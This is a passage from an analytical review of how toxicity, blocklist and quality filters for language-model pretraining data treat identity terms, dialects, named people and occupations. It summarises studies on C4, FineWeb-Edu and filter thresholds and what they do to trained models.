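A classifier can also react to a particular person's name. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) found that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. A filter that removes text scoring above 0.8 would remove the first sentence and keep the second.

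For a broader test, the researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. On average, a comment's toxicity score differed by just over 0.1 between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names. This difference is small, but it can move a comment across the threshold for being labelled toxic. The researchers estimated that swapping names could change the label of roughly 10 to 40% of the comments labelled toxic, depending on the threshold.

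All of these people were famous. The study shows that classifiers can learn associations with names, but not how they treat names they have rarely seen.

### Hostility without slurs

A classifier that relies on vocabulary misses hostile text that uses polite words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, with about five million queries. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies arguing against hate, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. All five also missed implicit hate speech, such as a pseudo-scientific claim that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. They missed it especially often when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

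These two errors would combine in a pretraining filter. In an invented example, a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of a community: 800 in members' own posts and other ordinary writing, 100 in abuse containing slurs, and 100 in politely worded hostility. The classifier removes 40% of the ordinary writing because of identity words, dialect and reclaimed slurs, 95% of the abuse with slurs, and 10% of the polite hostility.

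| Context | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 800 (80%) | 480 (83%) |
| Abuse with slurs | 100 (10%) | 5 (1%) |
| Polite hostility | 100 (10%) | 90 (16%) |

The corpus has lost 320 ordinary mentions, and it now contains one politely hostile mention for every five ordinary ones, up from one for every eight. A developer might still reasonably call the filter a success, because the overall hostile share falls from 20% to about 17%. That share would have risen instead if the hostile text had contained fewer slurs.

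### Does real abuse justify the higher scores?

These classifiers can reasonably be defended, because some words do occur more often in abuse. If more than half of the comments containing a word are toxic, a classifier that can't tell what a comment means will make fewer mistakes by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a classifier could learn to link African American English with abuse even from perfect labels, without any annotator bias. Prabhakaran and colleagues also acknowledge that names carry meaning, since comparing someone to Hitler is very different from comparing them to Gandhi.

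This defence works best for ambiguous text from the same source as the training comments, and much less well for a pretraining filter. Wikipedia editors' arguments contain few festival listings, medical leaflets or wedding announcements, so the toxic share of their comments containing "gay" is a poor guide to the toxic share of web pages containing it. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) treats the imbalance as selection bias, meaning that the labelled comments are an unrepresentative sample. The defence is also weaker for unambiguous text, since a film festival announcement is harmless however often other people use the same words as insults.

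For dialect, the defence depends on whether tweets in African American English are more toxic on average. Sap and colleagues assumed they aren't, and said that checking would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. If one dialect contains more swearing, a classifier that detects swearing will correctly score it higher. A developer would then have to decide whether to remove friendly swearing.

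The harm from a biased score also depends on how the score is used. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a website uses toxicity scores to choose which comments moderators review first, harmless comments containing "gay" might even appear sooner. A pretraining filter, however, normally deletes a document without anyone reading it.

### Have newer classifiers closed the gap?

The studies by Dixon, Sap and Prabhakaran and their colleagues tested classifiers from before 2020. Large language models can now classify hate speech and have largely overcome the simplest version of the problem.

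*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models from Chinese developers in September 2026, using 421 sentence templates from a public test called HateCheck, each filled with seven groups in turn. All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless text. GLM-5.3-Flash at first appeared to have a large bias, wrongly flagging 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But the full test contains reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these accounted for 8 of the model's 13 errors about Black people. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, and most other differences in false positives largely disappeared.

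Two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them, Hy4 Preview, classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce either gap. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training and could do worse on unfamiliar text.

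Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for classifiers. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs and compared their judgments with labels from members of the communities concerned. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The systems did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's instructions that allowed reclaimed language improved its results, but only because it then gave lower scores to friendly and hostile uses alike. Many of the systems tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind the current best, so newer models may do better.

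Other research is more encouraging. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared models' decisions with those of 1,854 people and found that larger models could judge posts in context much as people do, though biases remained. An earlier study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o recognised norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. Those experiments gave the models information about the person posting, which Chance and Chang's posts lacked. This may explain much of the difference in results. Most web pages are more like Chance and Chang's posts in this respect.

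Progress also varies by language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages and found that in nine of them, more capable systems were better at separating harmful from harmless text. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, even the more capable systems did little better than chance.

The best systems now produce far fewer false positives when a text merely names a group, but they still make errors about reclaimed slurs and some kinds of hostility. Pretraining filters benefit from this progress only if developers use the newer systems. Most of the classifiers used to filter well-known open corpora are small and need little compute, so the older studies are a better guide to their mistakes than the tests of large models.

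## Whose text do filters remove, and how much of it?

A classifier can make many mistakes about a group and still remove little of the text about it, because it may flag very few sentences of any kind. To measure how much text is lost, researchers have run filters on real web pages and counted what was left. The losses range from about 0.1% to all of the text, depending on the filter and on whether researchers counted pages written in a dialect, sentences that name a person, or pages run by people in a given occupation.

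### What a word list removed from C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without its word list, and with the English web pages Google's researchers started from.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All cleaning except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
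| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word, and the removed documents were on average about three times as long as those that stayed. The other cleaning rules, such as dropping very short pages and lines without closing punctuation, cut the text by 86%. If an entity's mentions were removed at the average rate, most of them were lost to rules unrelated to offensive language. The team didn't test whether these rules removed mentions evenly across contexts.

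They did test whose writing the word list removed, using a model that guesses a document's dialect from its vocabulary. Other researchers had built the model from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The word list removed 42% of the documents the model labelled as African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, 6.2% of those in white-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were in white-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English.

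These rates don't quite fit the document counts. Almost all the documents are in white-aligned English, so the overall removal rate should be close to 6%, but the counts give 7.6%. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between the dialects. A later count is also close to the original figure. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same dialect model on both versions of C4 and found 447,032 documents in African American English without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%.

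A more serious problem is that many of the labels appear to be wrong. Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American English to read a sample of the labelled documents from C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% therefore covers both real African American English and pages that only share some of its vocabulary, and the rate for real African American English alone could be higher or lower.

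Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but there were also clusters about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The team also checked 22 sets of identity words. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were more strongly linked to removal than words for race or ethnicity. In a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, so even if the team read 50 documents for each word, the margins of error would be wide, at about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

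Critics of blocklists can fairly object that the list deleted many harmless pages about lesbian and gay people. Defenders can fairly respond that most of the deleted pages, 78% and 64%, were sexual or offensive, and that the web's portrayal of lesbians in particular relies heavily on pornography. These points don't show how the list changed the mix of contexts, because that also depends on the pages it kept.

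Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 pages mention lesbians and the list removes 450 of them, of which 22%, or 99 pages, are harmless. If half of the original pages were harmless, the corpus keeps 401 harmless pages and 149 sexual or offensive ones, and the sexual or offensive share falls from 50% to 27%. If only 100 of the original pages were harmless, the corpus keeps one harmless page and 549 sexual or offensive ones. The 22% figure is therefore consistent with both a large improvement and the loss of almost all harmless pages. Dodge and colleagues did not report how many pages mentioned each word before filtering or how many harmless ones remained, so their audit does not show which case is closer to the truth.

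The listed words themselves, which include "sex", "porn" and some reclaimed slurs, are clearly missing from C4. As a result, T5, a Google language model whose vocabulary comes from C4, has no token for "sex" and represents it as "s" and "ex".

### How many mentions of well-known people disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how many mentions of named people seven filters would remove. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive and searched them for people's names. They looked up each person's gender and origin in a dataset built mainly from Wikidata, the public database that supports Wikipedia. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions. They divided people into "Western" and "post-colonial", and counted some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial.

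The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
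| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each toxicity classifier removed less than 1% of every group's mentions. The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed more of women's mentions than of men's, sometimes several times as much, and the paper concludes that these filters systematically make women scarcer in training data. The direction is right, but the effect is tiny, since C4's word list lowered women's share of mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%.

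Quality classifiers had the opposite effect, and it was much larger. The one modelled on OpenWebText raised women's share to 24.7%. If a developer applied both this classifier and C4's word list, and the two acted independently, about 64% of the mentions of Western women would remain, compared with 54% of those of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier give the quality classifiers less weight here because these classifiers don't target harmful text. That is reasonable when judging a safety measure, but the classifiers still remove those mentions from the training data.

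Some of the removed text that mentioned women was probably pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the samples overall. For post-colonial women, "model" was among the five most common occupations in the removed text but not in the original. The men whose mentions the filters removed had much the same occupations as men in general. As with C4's pages about lesbians, the removed mentions of women seem to have come disproportionately from sexual contexts.

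The lists also matched a lot of harmless text. The five most frequent matches from C4's list were "dick" (also a man's name), "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Hatebase's top five included "married to" and "of white". The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. Two developers who both report using a toxicity classifier may therefore have removed mostly different text.

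These low rates don't apply to C4 itself. For the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the benchmark counted a mention as lost only if its own sentence was flagged, whereas C4's filter deleted the whole page. If the word "sex" occurs anywhere in a long article, any mention of a politician in that article is lost too. Since the list removed 21% of C4's text, page-level losses for named people were probably well above 4%.

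The benchmark also covers only people prominent enough to be in Wikipedia and Wikidata, and it doesn't count references to groups, such as "Muslims" or "trans women".

### How filters treat mentions of women, transgender people and Central Americans

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), did look at references to groups. The researchers searched about 103,000 pages from the same Common Crawl archive for words for genders and nationalities, as well as for people's names. They ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on the sentences they found. Guardrails are models that check what users type into a finished chatbot and what it writes back.

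The table shows the percentage of sentences that C4's word list, Dolma's toxicity classifier and the three guardrails flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

| Group mentioned | C4's word list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
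| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

According to the paper, the researchers calculated the percentages in this table on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The 99.3% means that C4's word list flagged almost all the sentences about Central Americans that any of the filters flagged. The table therefore doesn't show that the word list removes nearly everything the web contains about Central Americans, or three quarters of what it contains about transgender people.

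Rates of this kind can be higher for the group whose sentences the word list flags less often. Suppose that filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, nine of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about another group, 50 of them because of the word list. The word list then accounts for 90% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50% of those about the second, although it flags more than five times as many sentences about the second.

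The published numbers don't fully match the described method either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, but they add up to only 77% for men. So it isn't clear exactly which sentences the researchers used, but they can't have been typical. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark, the same word list flagged between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions in pages from the same archive. And among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail judged only between 1.5% and 4.2% unsafe.

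C4's list consists largely of sexual vocabulary, while Hatebase, the list of slurs, flagged just 0.2% of the sentences about Central Americans. This suggests that many of those sentences came from pornography or sexual advertising, although the paper doesn't break them down by context. The results also vary by filter. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase both flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, so the abstract's statement that marginalised groups are over-flagged "across systems" is too broad for the pretraining filters.

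Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students decide which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Dolma's classifier flagged, for example, a sentence about how doctors examine warts. But the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample probably contained less clear-cut abuse and pornography than ordinary flagged text does. The students' agreement with each other was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. They found advertisements for sexual services especially hard to judge. In their notes, they gave the demeaning portrayal of sex workers as a reason to remove 41 sentences, and the visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep 22.

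The filters also missed some harmful text. MD-Judge classified 2,948 of the sentences that passed all four filters, or about 1%, as toxic or demeaning. Nobody checked how many of these classifications were correct.

### Which subjects and places quality filters remove

Quality classifiers remove far more text than toxicity classifiers, and what they remove depends on its subject and style. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Student newspapers are a convenient test because schools of all kinds publish them and census data describe the area around each school.

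Newspapers from richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher average scores, with correlations of about 0.3. The individual effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the demographic factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

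The subject of an article made a much larger difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. A student who writes in the first person about a family dinner is therefore at a disadvantage in any neighbourhood. These scores don't give the share of articles that a developer would remove, but they show a preference for news over daily life, the same tendency that skewed the portrayal in the invented example of a strict filter.

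The classifier's scores had little to do with accuracy or literary merit. It scored articles from unreliable news outlets about the same as articles from reliable ones. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning works, it rated poetry and plays below novels and non-fiction.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the best source for actual removal rates. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They used that page to identify the owner's interests, location and occupation, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. Because developers set different thresholds, the researchers simulated two extremes for most filters, removing only the lowest-scoring 10% of pages or keeping only the highest-scoring 10%.

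When the replica of GPT-3's classifier removed the bottom 10% of pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. When it kept only the top 10%, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers'. A classifier modelled on Wikipedia alone removed 20% of the pages by people who described themselves as "momma", twice the average rate. Another, modelled on pages that Wikipedia cites, removed 25% of quilters' pages. All five model-based quality filters gave lower scores to pages associated with less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak.

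The fixed rules that Google DeepMind developed for its Gopher model check such things as length, repetition and how often common words appear. They removed 47% of pages from women's fashion websites, the highest rate by any filter for any subject, and 19% of pages from law websites. Many of the fashion pages were product lists that had probably relied on pictures. All the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editors. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

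The filtering method affects how subjects rank even when the reference collection stays the same. Two of the ten filters, a classifier and a small language model, were both trained on Wikipedia, but their rankings of subjects had a correlation of only 0.38.

Language filters meant to keep English pages removed pages from some regions more often than others. One widely used language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a website in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. These figures cover only pages that had already passed another English test. Some of the removed pages contained several languages. Others were in English but mentioned so many foreign people, products or places that the detector scored them as less English. This could directly affect rarely mentioned entities, because an unfamiliar name can itself make a page more likely to be removed. The researchers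 found this by reading examples and didn't estimate how often it happens.

Lucy and colleagues measured who publishes a page, not whom it mentions, so their rates can't reveal a change in the mix of contexts.

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared different kinds of text about the same people. They took the sentences about named people that at least one word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, and checked how many the quality classifiers would keep. The classifier modelled on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones. By the retention formula, the flagged sentences' share of the text therefore grew by a factor of about 1.26. The classifier modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones, so their share grew less.

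This is a measured skew towards text that other filters flag as harmful. It may arise because flagged sentences often come from news and stories, which quality classifiers score highly, and rarely from product listings, which they score low. The other filters also flag a lot of text that isn't hostile, such as any sentence containing "nude", so the comparison doesn't show that hatred makes up more of what remains about anyone. Still, a developer can't rely on a quality classifier to clean up a group's portrayal.

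### What remains of African American English

Deleting much of a community's writing could also change what kind of writing is left. Deas and colleagues examined this for African American English, which they call African American Language. Across the corpora in their main comparison, the same unreliable dialect model classified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English.

The share of documents labelled as African American English was even lower in FineWeb-Edu, which contains only the pages from a larger corpus, FineWeb, that a classifier rated as educational. It was 0.0009%, or about 16,000 of 1.8 billion documents, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb. If the sample is representative, the educational filter removed about 96% of all documents and more than 99% of those labelled as African American English. Some of the removed pages were surely the lists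 of artists' names that confuse the dialect model, but this is still the largest loss that these counts imply for any dialect or group.

The researchers then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of texts in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans, all from a lightly filtered corpus. Thirteen of the 16 scored the African American English texts lower. Those texts were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters give long texts higher scores, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Most filters scored transcripts of conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics, and most scored tweets higher than hip-hop lyrics. But transcripts of everyday conversation are rare online, so their higher scores do little to keep African American English in a corpus.

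C4's word list changed how common some grammatical features were in the remaining text. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the dialect's most common feature before filtering but was much less common afterwards. Because such features vary with region and class, Deas and colleagues suggest that the filter affects some speakers more than others.

The team's three readers, all speakers of the dialect, also judged that 24.5% of the texts in the finished C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a language model to write. Both figures were higher before the word list removed well over a third of the documents labelled as African American English. Hip-hop lyrics also fell from nearly 15% of the documents to 12%. The readers agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict, so the evidence on stereotypes is weak, but it does not support the idea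 that this filter left mainly caricature behind.

C4 still contained a good deal of caricature. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

### When does a filter remove most of an entity's contexts?

A blocklist removes every ordinary use of the words on it. A model trained on C4 can still learn about sex from synonyms and from spellings that evade the list, such as words censored with asterisks, but the word itself never appears in its training data.

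Any filter that keeps a tenth of the web or less removes most of the contexts in which nearly any person or concept appears. But some kinds of text can lose much more than others, as African American English seems to have in FineWeb-Edu.

Filtering for C4 removed 42% of the African American English text. Developers usually apply several filters, and a second one would need to remove only 15% of what remained to bring the total loss above half.

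Toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions of well-known people, and even the most aggressive quality classifier that Stranisci and Hardmeier tried removed less than half. Page-level blocklists fall somewhere in between, but nobody has published a removal rate for mentions of named people under one. Nobody has published a rate for pages that mention gay, lesbian or transgender people or Central Americans either, although the word list clearly removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people.

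The claim has not been tested for the entities most likely to suffer from such a loss. Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark omits anyone without a Wikidata entry. Lucy and colleagues considered only occupations and other social roles that appeared at least 1,000 times, and Stranisci and colleagues left regions with fewer than 50 sentences out of their main analysis. These are sensible precautions against unreliable percentages, but they mean a village, a minor poet or a small religious community would not appear in any of the results.

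## What happens to a model as the filter is made stricter?

Most of the removal rates above are for a filter at one setting. A developer using a classifier can get almost any removal rate by moving the threshold, and a few research teams have trained models on the resulting datasets to see what changes.

### One classifier at three thresholds

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, looked for ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to score pages from FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus, by how medical they were, and reported results for three cut-offs.

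| Cut-off | Medical pages removed | Share of removed pages that are medical | Other pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 45% | about 12% |
| Balanced | 85% | about 72% | about 3% |
| Cautious | 51% | 94% | about 0.3% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's numbers, assuming that medical pages are about as long as other pages and so make up roughly 9% of the corpus.

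At the strict cut-off, which removed 20% of the corpus's text, only 45% of the deleted pages were medical, a precision of 0.45. The balanced cut-off gives the best combined score for precision and the share of medical pages caught, but it would have left 15% of the medical pages in. The classifier was good at telling the two kinds of page apart, scoring a random medical page higher than a random non-medical one about 98% of the time. Precision was still low because non-medical pages outnumber medical ones about ten to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongly deleted pages.

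Glarou and Jaggi filtered at the strict cut-off because earlier research had found that a model quickly learns a subject from the few documents a filter misses. They used the cautious cut-off to choose pages for training the model to predict medical text badly, because each wrongly chosen page would damage something they wanted the model to keep.

Both choices follow from how bad the developer considers each error relative to the other. A developer who considers a missed page ten times as bad as a wrongly deleted one should delete any page with more than a one in eleven chance of being medical. Wrongly deleting a page does almost no harm to the developer, because billions of others remain. The harm can be much greater for an entity with only a hundred pages, but the developer doesn't take that into account.

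The 12% is also an average over all non-medical pages. The paper's definition of "medical" excluded pregnancy, childcare, mental illness and public health, but a classifier would probably mistake pages on these subjects for medicine far more often than it would a bread recipe. The filter could then remove much of the text about an association of midwives. Glarou and Jaggi did not report which non-medical pages the filter removed, but they did test the trained models on biology, which they wanted to keep. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, filtering made each token of the correct answer to a biology question roughly a third less likely on average. Answers on other general subjects barely changed. Some of the drop in biology must come from medical pages that the filter removed correctly, since medical writing contains a lot of biology.

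### Stricter toxicity filters

The broadest public test of filter settings is an older study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). In it, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. They used the version of C4 without the word-list filter. To filter for toxicity, they scored every document with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. On C4, a threshold of 0.9 removes 5% of the data and one of 0.3 removes 39%.

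The team had each model continue three kinds of prompt, and counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. For toxic and harmless prompts, the table shows the percentage that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For prompts that mention a gender, race or religion, it shows the average percentage of continuations that were toxic, which the paper calls representational bias. The final column shows each model's average score on four tests of recognising toxic text, after extra training on labelled examples. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.

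| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Identity prompts | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the least toxic documents | 92% | 87.8 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 90.1 |
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 3.9 | 88.9 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 84.3 | 41.9 | 3.9 | 88.3 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | 81.1 | 40.3 | 3.1 | 88.1 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 71.3 | 34.8 | 2.4 | 87.5 |
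| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 87.3 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 | 84.3 |
| C4's word list | 79% | 74.7 | 31.8 | 2.3 | 87.3 |

Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Recognition declined only slightly until the strictest setting, where most of the loss came from two sets of hateful posts designed to be hard for detectors. On the harder set, the score fell from 84.2 without a filter to 75.6. The models trained on filtered versions of the Pile showed the same trade-off, with smaller changes at the strictest setting. Developers now use language models to label training data, as Glarou and Jaggi did, and a model that has seen little hostility may be worse at finding it in the next corpus.

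General ability also declined, with average scores on question-answering tests falling by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 2.7% at 0.3. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may explain this, but removing the *least* toxic 8% of C4 raised the average by 1.7%.

The removal rates are far higher than in Stranisci and Hardmeier's sentence-level benchmark, where Perspective API removed about 0.1% of mentions of well-known people. The two studies used different web pages, but the gap supports the suspicion that filters remove many more mentions when they delete whole documents.

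Toxic continuations of identity prompts fell from 3.9% to 1.2% in models trained on strictly filtered text, a difference well outside the paper's margins of error. This is some of the best evidence against a simple version of the worry about skew, in which toxicity filters leave mostly abuse about social groups and models trained on the filtered text therefore write more of it.

But the name "representational bias" overstates what this measure covers. It counts toxic continuations and does not test which jobs, traits or situations a model links with a group. Perspective API also did both the filtering and the grading. A politely worded claim that an ethnic group is dishonest could pass the filter, and a model that learned to repeat it could still be graded as non-toxic. Older versions of Perspective scored words such as "gay" as too toxic, so a model that had learned to avoid them would get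 a better score without treating gay people any better. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl and colleagues, 2021) had already warned of harm to underrepresented groups.

### Stricter quality filters

Longpre and colleagues also tested the quality classifier that Google used for PaLM. The classifier gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They tried four settings on C4, and one reversed filter that deleted the highest-scoring documents.

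| Quality filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Identity prompts | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.1 | 41.8 | 3.4 | 88.8 |
| Mildest | 91% | 85.4 | 46.0 | 3.8 | 88.7 |
| Mild | 84% | 86.3 | 44.0 | 4.2 | 89.7 |
| Strict | 73% | 85.2 | 44.8 | 4.3 | 89.8 |
| Strictest | 46% | 86.5 | 44.7 | 4.0 | 90.3 |
| Reversed | 73% | 86.3 | 44.3 | 4.1 | 87.9 |

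Every quality filter raised toxic generation on all three kinds of prompt, but the increase did not grow steadily with strictness. For identity prompts, the increase may be partly chance, because each figure has a margin of error of 0.6 to 0.8 points and the ranges for the filtered and unfiltered models overlap. All the comparisons also depend on the same unfiltered result, which is 3.4 in this table but 3.9 in the paper's toxicity experiment. Using 3.9 as the baseline would remove most of the increase.

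Toxic text in the filtered data could explain only part of a rise in toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that quality classifiers kept a higher share of the sentences that other filters flagged than of the rest. In the Pile, books had high quality scores and also the most profanity and sexual content. But in C4, Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between documents with high and low quality scores. The reversed filter also raised toxic generation, so counting toxic words in the filtered corpus would not have predicted the models' behavior.

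Quality filtering improved average question-answering performance, with the largest gain, 2.5%, at the mildest setting and a gain of 0.7% at the strictest. Questions about books were the exception, with accuracy falling by 2.2% at the mildest setting and 6.7% at the strictest, even though books were among the texts the classifier had learned to prefer.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Saada and colleagues, 2025), a later study originally titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, offers a possible reason why a filter can fail to favour the text used as its example of good writing. Quality classifiers of this kind score pages on whatever separates the reference collection from ordinary web text, so pages score higher when they resemble the parts of that collection that are *least* like the web. In effect, the filter also filters the reference collection. The study found that such filtering can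 raise a model's scores on standard tests without making it better at predicting the high-quality text itself.

Suppose the reference collection is Wikipedia, which includes chatty pages about local bands as well as formal ones about treaties. A classifier would give more weight to the formal style because the rest of the web has less of it. As the developer makes the filter stricter, the remaining pages about a local band would become narrower than even Wikipedia's own coverage. This is an inference, because Saada and colleagues measured test scores and prediction, not the portrayal of entities.

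### Does the share of unsafe material matter, or the amount?

A stricter filter can reduce the number of hostile mentions of an entity while increasing their share of all its mentions. To predict the effect on a model, we need to know whether the number or the share matters more. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *No Safe Dose*, a study of image generators. They trained the same model on seven sets of captioned pictures that differed in size and in the proportion of unsafe images, such as nudity, violence or weapons. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each model. Nine tenths of the prompts were adversarial, meaning designed to elicit unsafe pictures.

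| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| About 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Two of the models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images. When those images were mixed with about 8 million others, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe, compared with 26.2% when they were part of a set of 1 million. Cutting the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,000 without changing their share of the training set made no significant difference.

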